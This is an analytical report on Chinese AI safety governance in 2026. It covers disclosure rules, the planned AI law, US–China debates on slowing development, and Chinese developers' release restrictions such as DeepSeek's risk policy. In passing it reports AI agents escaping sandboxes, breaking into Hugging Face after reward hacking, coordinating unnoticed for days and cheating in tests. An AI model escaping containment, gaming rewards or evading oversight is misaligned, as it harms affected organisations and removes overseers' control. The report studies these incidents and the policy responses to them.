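If Phoenix's wording is accurate, the statement is an appeal rather than a legal duty. Chinese laws usually express a duty with 应当 ("shall"), while 需 ("need to") is looser. 主动 ("on one's own initiative") suggests that companies would act without an order. The statement has no deadline or penalty. An official can't create a legal duty at a press conference in any case, and companies send their incident reports to CAC, not the NDRC.

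The recipient is harder to establish, because the sentence does not name one. The verb 披露 ("disclose") suggests the public, since Chinese lawyers use it for information that listed companies publish for investors, whereas the incident rules use 报告 ("report") for telling the authorities. But the mention of vulnerabilities suggests a more limited audience, because the 2021 rules restrict the publication of unrepaired flaws and a company could not safely publish every flaw its model found. Wang Ruomeng may have meant different recipients for different kinds of information, or may not have had a precise procedure in mind.

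The setting also suggests caution. The briefing was about new sources of economic growth, and much of it concerned getting more industries to use AI. *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警，做好兜底性、普惠性社会保障*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports plans to promote AI in mining, work at heights and disaster relief, along with measures on jobs and on tracing the misuse of AI. The article does not include the disclosure sentence.

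Still, an official from a powerful ministry apparently listed incidents among the things AI companies should disclose. A Chinese developer that wanted to publish an account of an escaped agent could cite the remark in its defence. That defence would be weak if CAC objected, but before November developers had nothing similar to cite.

### The planned AI law

China does not yet have a general AI law. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said the government would speed up the legislative process for an "Artificial Intelligence Law". At the same briefing, he praised Chinese companies for releasing models with a trillion parameters, so the timing alone does not show that the break-in prompted the promise.

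In November Wang Ruomeng gave more detail about what the legislation would cover. According to *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警*, a report in 联合早报, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, the government will speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. It will also improve laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. This could mean one broad law, several narrower ones or both. Press accounts of the two briefings give no date for a draft.

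The text of the planned law has not been published, so it is premature to call it one of the world's most comprehensive frameworks for AI safety, as the news site ifeng (凤凰网) does. A law covering the whole life of an AI system could apply to unreleased models, which the 2023 rules on generative AI leave out. It could also just repeat general principles, as the AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law does.

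Wang Ruomeng also promised to make compliance easier through transition periods, guidance and "regulatory sandboxes" for particular industries. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets a company try a product under supervision with some protection from penalties, and is different from the sandboxes used to test agents. OhmyNews reports that Framework 3.0 provides for such arrangements, with entry requirements and conditions for exemption from liability. This could help disclosure if companies had to share their incidents in return for the exemption, but otherwise it would protect them without giving the public any more information.

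The most recent proposal, a set of draft rules on data for AI, also offers leniency. The National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, published it in late November. etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that AI companies would have to set up emergency procedures and a channel for users' complaints. A company that had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions could argue for reduced liability or none. etnet mentions no duty to disclose an incident. The omission is not strong evidence, because the draft is mainly about data, but the draft could have turned the November appeal into a written rule.

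### How officials use the American incidents

Chinese officials have used the American break-ins as a warning about AI in general. Wang Lihong did so in September, as did TC260 in the box on unexpected behaviour. Using them this way is the most helpful for safety because it gives Chinese regulators a reason to prepare for the same failure in Chinese models. The warning has also entered diplomacy. 聯合新聞網's *陸媒報導11月舉行對話 中美推進AI風險通報機制* reports that Chinese negotiators want to settle which loss-of-control events the two governments must notify each other about.

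Officials have also criticised closed American models since before the break-in became public. In July MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident* reports that Anthropic had admitted adding tracking code to stop others from copying its models. Chen later listed closed ecosystems among the ways some countries hold back others' technology.

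TC260 makes the technical argument more carefully, writing that the developer of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone and that outsiders have difficulty auditing them. The criticism is fair, but TC260 acknowledges in the same paragraph that people can remove the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can repair every copy. Openness would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because a developer of open models could just as easily lose track of its agents in an internal test.

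Finally, officials have claimed some credit. Wang Ruomeng said in November that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international security incident, with fairly good results, according to the financial news service 人民财讯. He did not name the model or the incident in that account, but he almost certainly meant the intrusion at Hugging Face. Outlook India reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

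Hugging Face's choice supports the Chinese case for open models in defensive work. Investigators have to show the model real attack code, which a heavily restricted model may refuse to examine. They can also run an open model without sending sensitive logs to another company. But attackers also benefit from having fewer restrictions and running models privately. Like the models it helped investigate, GLM-5.2 has cheated in tests, so it is not obviously better behaved than they are.

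## How does the Chinese debate about AI risk differ from the American one?

Chinese and American specialists worry about much the same dangers from AI. They differ more over how urgent the dangers are and whether anyone should slow down. According to Outlook India, Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Americans have argued over whether advanced AI threatens human survival, while Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable.

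In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump refused. No Chinese executive of similar standing is known to have joined them. Chinese state media described the proposed slowdown as a plan to hold China back. The clearest Chinese warning about AI risk came from a scientist writing for Party officials.

### The American argument over slowing down

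On 28 July, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington* reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of "automated AI development", in which AI systems help build better AI systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

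The staff letter also had support from company leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone.

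In early September, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who had just quit Anthropic, gave a harsher warning. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building the technology sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

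Amodei published his own essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. His two main reasons for slowing down were AI's growing ability to build its successors and the July attack on Hugging Face. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) quotes his worry that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet", which would be a much larger attack. Altman and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, agreed with Amodei about pacing.

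Some critics suspected the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request that Washington loosen antitrust law so that AI companies could cooperate on safety. He said a few companies in Silicon Valley should not set the rules and "pull up the ladder behind them". Gomez competes with those companies, but his objection is serious because an agreement among rivals to develop products more slowly could also protect their profits.

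Gomez also complained that people present a 10 per cent chance of extinction as if they had calculated it, when it is only a gut feeling. He is right that there are no past cases from which to calculate such a number. A guess by someone who builds these systems can still be a reason for caution, but it isn't enough to determine how much caution is justified.

Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, opposed new AI safety laws and called the conflict between safety and speed false, according to 凤凰网. He profits from fast AI development because AI developers are his main customers.

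Trump was the most important opponent of a slowdown. He rejected AI safety rules three times in three days, by Scribner's count in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). He also phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

On 28 September, the day before he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies, Trump told *Time* magazine that the Justice Department and the FBI were his guardrails. Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) reports that he thinks companies should police their own conduct and that regulation could put them out of business. Criminal investigation works less well for an AI agent that breaks into a company without anyone intending it than for a person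 who misuses AI, and it usually starts after the damage is done.

Trump softened his position on AI rules in November, after the Democrats won Congress. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working with Democrats on them. According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, his condition was that new rules must not leave the United States in "a deep second position" to China. His comments made a compromise more likely but didn't commit him to one, because he didn't specify any safeguard he would accept.

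### Human control without a slowdown

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. He asked the authorities to monitor both the risks inherent in AI and those that follow from it. He has since used much the same words with Trump.

Few people in either country would disagree with Xi that humans should control AI. In September, for example, Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to ensure this. Xi's phrase matters in China because officials can quote him when they propose stricter rules, although officials who want to spread AI through every industry can quote him just as easily. The phrase includes no test for whether a system is under control and doesn't specify what a developer should do if a system fails one.

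The government was much more hostile to Amodei's essay. Amodei wanted a slower pace, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and he called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" to the world. Asked about the essay on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also said all parties should work together.

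Global Times had gone further the day before, with an editorial calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026) lists the three measures the newspaper objected to: the ban on chip and equipment sales, action against "distillation" (training a model on the answers of a more advanced one) and tighter security against theft of model weights.

The first two are plainly aimed at Chinese companies. American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation days earlier, and China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies used the technique. The third is less clearly containment, because protecting a model's weights also keeps them from criminals, and Chinese companies with closed models have the same reason to protect theirs.

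Zaobao's *《环球时报》指Anthropic吁放缓AI发展是“冷战剧本”* reports that the Global Times editorial accepted that rapid progress had brought safety risks and the threat of losing control, and called these a problem for all humanity. The editorial argued that shutting China out would make them worse. It objected mainly to Amodei's remedy and to who would benefit from it.

Zeng Yi came closest to the American warnings. He heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works under the city government, and sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI. On 30 September he published an article in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains Party officials. According to Colville's summary, Zeng argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, until it is guaranteed to be controllable. He also wanted people to stay involved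 whenever AI improves itself, and governments to agree internationally on "safety red lines".

Zeng warned that a disaster comparable to Chernobyl was only a matter of time if the world kept putting competition before governance and hiding problems in "information silos". He pointed to the trouble OpenAI and Anthropic had had controlling their agents, and told officials not to treat superintelligence as science fiction. A couple of weeks earlier, Huang had claimed that nobody in China talked about AI doom. Zeng's article shows that this claim was too sweeping, although Colville thinks many of the article's ideas were new to the officials who read it.

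Z.ai would find it hard to meet Zeng's conditions. Its founder, Tang Jie, has said the company aims for superintelligence and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. On 11 July he told staff in a memo that "anything short of the summit is failure". The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* reports that Z.ai would put research on artificial general intelligence, which would match or surpass human intellect, ahead of short-term sales. One of the four parts of the "Touch High Plan" was a system that trains itself.

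Another part was safety. Tang wanted to build human ethics, social norms and national laws into the model's basic values instead of adding safeguards afterwards. OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* quotes his aim that AI should serve human welfare and be loyal to the laws of the state. He also promised to spend on the order of 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) on methods for examining how a model works internally.

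That is a large sum for safety research if Z.ai spends it. OhmyNews argues that values built in so deeply would be impossible to remove by retraining. However, Tang was describing a plan, and Z.ai publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power could try to remove those values. People in American debates usually demand that AI serve human interests, whereas Tang puts obedience to the state's laws alongside human welfare.

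In November, Tang described self-improving AI as a critical route to general intelligence that would also create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). Like Tang, Amodei is building technology he warns about, but he concluded that the industry should slow down. Tang is not known to have drawn that conclusion.

Other Chinese researchers combine ambition with caution. On 17 September, a group from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage route to self-improving AI. In the first stage, the AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed, and in the last, it keeps refining the methods used to improve it. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, the group gave no timetable. They called for strict safeguards, including testing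 each update in a verified environment before deployment.

### Who may speak, and where

The American warnings reached the public directly, often from people inside the companies. Coxon resigned and posted his accusations online, and more than a thousand employees signed a letter with their managers' approval. State legislators questioned officials about the Hugging Face break-in at a public hearing, and journalists uncovered incidents that companies had not announced. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic mentioned existential dangers in its IPO prospectus.

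| Channel | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads | Amodei's public essay | Tang's memo to staff, which the press obtained or received |
| Employees | Coxon's resignation, the open letter | No comparable protest known |
| Scientists | Public statements, often critical of companies and government | Zeng's article in a Party newspaper |
| Meetings | Hearings where legislators question officials | Forums of scientists and companies |
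| News media | Often adversarial | State newspapers relay experts' warnings in general terms |

In China, the best-documented warnings come from experts whom the state already consults or whose views it is willing to print. For example, He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said at a Shanghai forum held as part of the 2026 World Laureates Forum that AI must never become an opaque "black box". The state-run *Science and Technology Daily* covered the meeting, and *Global Times* repeated the story and added an interview with Dong Yinpeng of the safety company Fangcun AI.

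Dong said the usual approach of building a system and then finding and repairing its weaknesses was "becoming increasingly inadequate". He also said that some models could already carry out attacks autonomously and that more capable ones might threaten critical infrastructure. He named no company in those remarks. Zeng, like CAC's officials before him, took his examples of failure from American companies. A Chinese expert can probably warn about loss of control quite freely as long as the warning does not accuse a Chinese developer or the government.

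People can speak frankly about other subjects at industry forums. In January, Z.ai and Tsinghua University hosted a conference where leading researchers from Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent discussed how far they were behind the United States. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said China lacked enough people willing to take "very risky bets" on unproven research ideas. A Chinese technology account published a transcript, and ChinaTalk translated about half of it in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. ChinaTalk highlighted competition, open models and business, with no sign of an argument about whether the goal itself was safe.

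The Chinese channels have the advantage of reaching officials directly. Zeng made his case to people who run ministries and provinces, in a newspaper they have reason to take seriously, while Amodei had to persuade a president who called the whole subject a hoax. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials debated Zeng's advice or ignored it, and an engineer at a Chinese laboratory has no obvious way to tell the public that an executive's account is wrong.

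A weakness of American openness is that executives can use public warnings to advertise their models' power or to shape rules in their favour. Coxon's criticism is harder to explain that way because he aimed it at his former employers.

### What surveys show

The Chinese public seems more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos warns that its online respondents in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, so the real gap may be smaller. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026.

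People can be enthusiastic about useful AI products and still fear losing control of AI, and Ipsos's question did not separate the two. American opinion on policy is clearer, since two thirds of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI in the October 2026 survey that National Law Review cited, a position closer to Amodei's than to Trump's.

American AI experts have been more hopeful about AI than the American public. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Pew did not survey experts in China, so the main evidence about their views is Tse's judgement. It carries some weight because his organisation works with specialists in both countries, but he did not measure how many hold each view.

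### Are Chinese models too weak to meet these risks?

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested another reason for the difference. On 17 September he told reporters in Shanghai that American developers' huge computing power might let them perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they felt the risks too. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* reports that he also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

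Xu admitted that he was partly guessing. According to 凤凰网, which used a version of the interview that Huawei released in October, he said that perhaps only the American companies know how advanced their models are. He contrasted them with Chinese developers, whose models are mostly open and whose progress is easier to follow. Huawei also has a commercial interest in faster development, since it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced models.

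His premise has some support. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with it. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the South China Morning Post that American companies still appeared "several months ahead" and had more computing power for running their models. In hacking tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also solved only about half as many ExploitGym tasks as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

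But a gap of several months is short. Yao said in January that once someone has proved a method works, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months. If Chinese models stay that far behind American ones, some could match the hacking skill of OpenAI's July models by early or mid-2027. This projection is rough because the gap varies by skill. For example, GLM-5.3 was already slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities.

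A shortage of chips would also not prevent an incident on the scale of July's attack, which involved hundreds of agents. DeepSeek's training platform runs millions of sandboxes a day. Most of them probably do small jobs, but DeepSeek clearly has enough computing power to run thousands of agents at once.

Outsiders may also underestimate Chinese developers' progress on AI self-improvement. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many in the West do, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. On the day Xu spoke, Tang announced that an agent based on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work of getting a related model to run on Chinese chips. He said the work took two weeks and let the model process 3.2 times as much. According to the Chinese business news service Yicai, he thought full self-improvement was still far off but that a first loop, in which models improve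 the systems that run them, was working.

Xu's claim is weakest on what Chinese developers can perceive, because DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba have all published accounts of reward hacking, the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in. They may not yet have seen it in a model skilled enough to do comparable harm, but that is a narrower claim than Xu's.

His advice does not follow from his premise either. A company that speeds up until it feels the danger may discover it through an accident. Chinese developers can study the detailed American reports before speeding up, and TC260's latest framework already draws on such reports. Faster development would give Chinese researchers stronger models to examine, but that helps only if their tests and safeguards improve at least as quickly.

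### Each country is the other's reason to keep going

Trump's main argument against slowing AI development is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said on 13 September, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "nothing else will matter" if Beijing takes the lead. Trump told *Time* that China wanted every data centre the United States might refuse to build.

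He also told CBS that China had no guardrails, which is wrong. China requires developers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment, and American federal law does not. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while CAC finished its rules. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Korea Times that China is "no longer a convincing excuse" for inaction in Washington. Trump's claim is closer to the truth for unreleased models, because China has no binding rule on how capable they may become or how quickly.

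The Chinese argument about AI risk starts from China's position behind the United States in AI. Hall, Che and Baptista report in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that Chinese researchers and state media think a slowdown at the frontier would help American companies keep their lead. Even an agreement that treated both countries alike would preserve that lead, because it would fix their relative positions at the time of signing. A Chinese official could therefore believe every American warning about AI and still reject such an agreement.

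The two arguments rest on conflicting views of how far China's models are behind. Xu argues for speeding up because they may be too far behind to face the risks. Trump says they are close enough that American rules could let China take the lead. A gap of several months supports neither argument very well. It is short enough to justify Chinese developers preparing now, and it gives American companies some time to improve their safeguards before they would lose the lead.

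Amodei wants to keep China behind while seeking its cooperation. He has said that a global slowdown needs China, and he told CBS that his proposal's "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. His distrust predates the essay, since Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes his warning in July about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones. Chip restrictions make sense on that view, because a larger lead would let American companies slow down at less risk.

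Those restrictions also give China a reason to refuse. Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a similar problem with the Associated Press, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing power. Amodei could answer that a government doesn't have to trust a rival to make a deal with it, but he would still have to offer China something worth more than the chips.

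## Why are Chinese developers starting to hold models back?

In the autumn of 2026, several leading Chinese developers became less willing to release their strongest models in full. Alibaba launched a flagship model without publishing its weights, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities before release, and DeepSeek published conditions under which it would withhold weights. The developers probably changed course mainly because hackers had begun to use Chinese open models and the government had proposed to ban exports of AI that could attack important targets. Alibaba also had a commercial reason.

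These measures mainly address what other people might do with a model. They would do less to stop a developer's own agents from escaping during a test, and nothing published about them includes a promise to tell the public if that happened.

### Earlier promises

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Their main promises were to red-team their own models (attack them to look for severe threats), be open about what their frontier models could and couldn't do, and set up internal structures to keep the models secure (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). The text closely resembled the Seoul Commitments, which AI companies from several countries had made at a summit earlier that year. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments at the summit.

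The promise of openness had little visible effect. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks, but that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce their findings. DeepSeek may therefore have kept its promise to look for severe threats, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

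In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a more precise method in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line should strengthen its safeguards and limit deployment. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The framework is voluntary, but it gave Chinese companies a detailed example of a safety policy that can lead a developer not to release a model.

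### The autumn restrictions

Alibaba's decision affects users most directly. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that the company had unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights, so nobody else can download or customise the full version. Qwen is among the most downloaded families of open models in the world.

Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before publishing it in early November. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to the model that had reached the internet from a sandbox in August. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai had instead carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, which gave defenders a head start.

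Developers can reduce a model's hacking skills by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun AI told Bloomberg that this was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect". The method suits open models because a skill the model never learned is missing from every copy, including copies run elsewhere without the filters on the developer's website.

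But a determined group could retrain a copy of the model to restore its hacking skills. Because of dangers like this, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, recommends tiered release, with more conditions on the most capable models. Removing hacking skills may also make a model less useful to defenders, who have to find flaws before they can fix them. Ding and Anderson report that the new Chinese models are better at defence, which would be impressive if independent testers confirmed it.

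On 4 November, twenty organisations launched a voluntary pact on AI agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) names the government research academy CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and Douyin among them. One of the pact's eight measures covers safety and calls for risk assessment, monitoring while agents run, controls on their behaviour, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when something abnormal happens. Under the pact, users should keep final control over important matters.

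Monitoring and circuit breakers would help against agents like OpenAI's, which worked together for days before the company understood what they were doing. However, much of the pact aims to get different companies' agents to work together and to spread their use. 联合早报 mentions no inspections, penalties or duty to disclose incidents.

### DeepSeek's conditions for release

DeepSeek published the most detailed of the new policies on 3 December. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives its title as *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) describes it as the company's internal framework for assessing and managing these risks.

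For each risk, DeepSeek sorts a new model by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the global frontier, both of which change over time.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analyse the red lines, reduce the risks, test without guardrails, obtain approval and consider a staged release |
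| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analyse the red lines, obtain approval, and show and record a sufficient safety margin |

In a red-line analysis, a company estimates how much risk remains after it has added its safeguards, and how far that is from a level it considers unacceptable. That distance is the safety margin. None of the published accounts gives a figure for a sufficient margin. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. That is reasonable in a field with little data on disasters, but it makes it easier for a company that badly wants to release a model to decide that its margin is sufficient.

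In a test without guardrails, DeepSeek switches off the filters that protect users of its online service. The test shows what anyone who downloads the model could do with it. IT之家 lists the test under L2, but TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says it applies to every model DeepSeek is considering for open release.

An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the open release of any DeepSeek model at L2 or above. According to 硬件档案馆 (2026), in *DeepSeek设伦理委员会管开源，真能管住AI的安全风险吗？*, a commentary on the policy, the members come from management and from teams including security, law, policy, model development, products and operations. The commentary argues that this mix should produce more balanced decisions, because the model team wants to release quickly and the security team wants to reduce risk. The committee may include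 outside experts, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, but they are optional, so it could consist entirely of employees of a company that gains from a successful launch.

The public can read the summary of the policy, but the record justifying an L3 model's release is internal. Press accounts mention no promise to publish test results or the committee's decisions. DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year.

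The conditions described in the press apply mainly to release, but Bnews reports that the framework covers a model's whole life, including development. Covering development could matter more for loss of control, because an agent that breaks out of an internal test does its damage before any committee votes on releasing its weights.

### A model that is only dangerous in one way

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is as good at hacking as the best closed models. It is worse than those models at biology but slightly better than any open one. Its manipulation skills, and the abilities that could help it escape human control, are weaker than those of the best open model.

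The model is therefore L3 for cyberattacks, L2 for biology and L1 for the other two risks. DeepSeek assesses each risk separately rather than averaging the results, so the cyberattack rating alone is enough to trigger the strictest conditions.

The testers switch off the model's filters and have it attack practice networks. It breaks into poorly defended ones but fails against a simulated power company. If the red line is a successful attack on critical infrastructure, the model has not crossed it. The committee still has to decide whether the model is far enough from that line, since a skilled group could download the model and train it further. For biology, the committee needs to see a red-line analysis and suitable safeguards, but the policy does not require the same proof that the model is far enough from the line.

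If DeepSeek can't show a large enough margin for hacking, it can delay the release, release another version instead or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia, a business publication. Suppose it retrains the model on data with fewer examples of attacks, and the model's hacking skill drops below the frontier but stays above that of the best open model. The model would then be L2 in that area, and the committee could approve a staged release.

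DeepSeek might also offer the original version through its website and programming interface, where it can watch for attacks and block users. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for one channel does not cover the other. If DeepSeek then released a new model without its weights, outsiders might be unable to tell whether the committee had found a danger or the company simply expected to make more money that way.

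Because the reference points move, the outcome could also change while the model stays the same. If a rival published an even better hacking model six months later, DeepSeek's original version would drop to L1 in that area, and DeepSeek could release it after the ordinary assessment. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model protects few people when anyone can download a stronger one. But if several developers followed the same rule, each release could make the next one easier to justify, and a model could become L1 while remaining very dangerous.

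### Did the government make them do it?

The strongest outside pressure came from the Ministry of Commerce. In October it proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The proposal could also restrict the deployment abroad of large language models that count as "world-leading". It was still a draft when Ding and Anderson described it in November, and no final version is known.

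Such a ban would be a serious problem for open models, because a company can refuse to sell an online service to customers in a particular country but can't keep published weights inside China. If the final rule treats publication as an export, a developer whose model is good at hacking would have to weaken it or keep it closed. The draft therefore gives companies a good reason to act before the rule is final, and it is consistent with their focus on hacking. The NDRC's promise in early November of new safety standards also suggested that stricter rules were coming.

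The timing does not establish that the draft prompted these decisions. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 two months before the draft appeared. Tencent released Hy4 only weeks after it, and changing what a model learns in training usually takes longer than adding a filter, so Tencent may have started earlier, either for its own reasons or because it expected the draft.

The draft has a strategic purpose as well as a safety one. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hackers in the Asia-Pacific region, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees AI hacking skills as "strategic assets". A government that thinks this way wants to keep the skills from foreigners but has no reason to stop its own companies from developing them.

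### Hackers, customers and safety

In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The report embarrassed DeepSeek and may help explain why the company, whose models had been so open, published a policy two months later.

However, the new policy might not prevent a repeat, because a model doesn't have to be near the frontier to help a hacker, and DeepSeek can still publish an L1 model after an ordinary assessment.

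Commercial interest is a more convincing explanation for Alibaba than for DeepSeek. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and customers who can't download its best model have to pay to use it online. It still gives away other models, and TechNode reported on 4 December that it had openly released Qwen4-35B-A3B. Even with no worries about safety, a company might well publish smaller models to attract programmers and keep the flagship for paying customers.

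DeepSeek has more to lose from holding models back, because open weights are one of its main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Inc. Russia. The magazine notes that customers who need to keep confidential data on their own machines could switch to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that open source was an unshakeable principle, even for the most powerful models, and that he saw no advantage in closing them. His remarks come from Russian retellings cited in Аргументы и факты's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, so the wording is uncertain. If they are roughly accurate, the December policy was a substantial retreat, though DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights and has not announced that it will withhold any particular model.

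There is also some evidence of real concern about safety. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models' skills in hacking, and soon in biology, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, a July newsletter article from Free Systems, had raised the possibility that China would become reluctant to release models once they were truly dangerous. The autumn restrictions are consistent with that idea, but also with the simpler explanation that companies wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

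DeepSeek's list of risks includes biology, manipulation and loss of control, which an export ban on attack tools would give it no reason to assess. Either it takes these wider risks seriously or it had another audience in mind, possibly European regulators. The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", and the law's code of practice names almost exactly the same four risks. DeepSeek may have wanted a policy it could show in Europe, or may just have borrowed a well-known list.

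The evidence suggests that misuse and the expected export rules drove the cuts to models' hacking skills, while profit is at least as good an explanation for the closed Qwen flagship. DeepSeek's policy is the best evidence of broader concern about safety, but it would be much stronger evidence if the company delayed or withheld a model it could have profited from releasing.

### How do the promises compare with American ones?

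American companies had been restricting some of their models for months. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Several American developers also publish frontier safety policies, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable.

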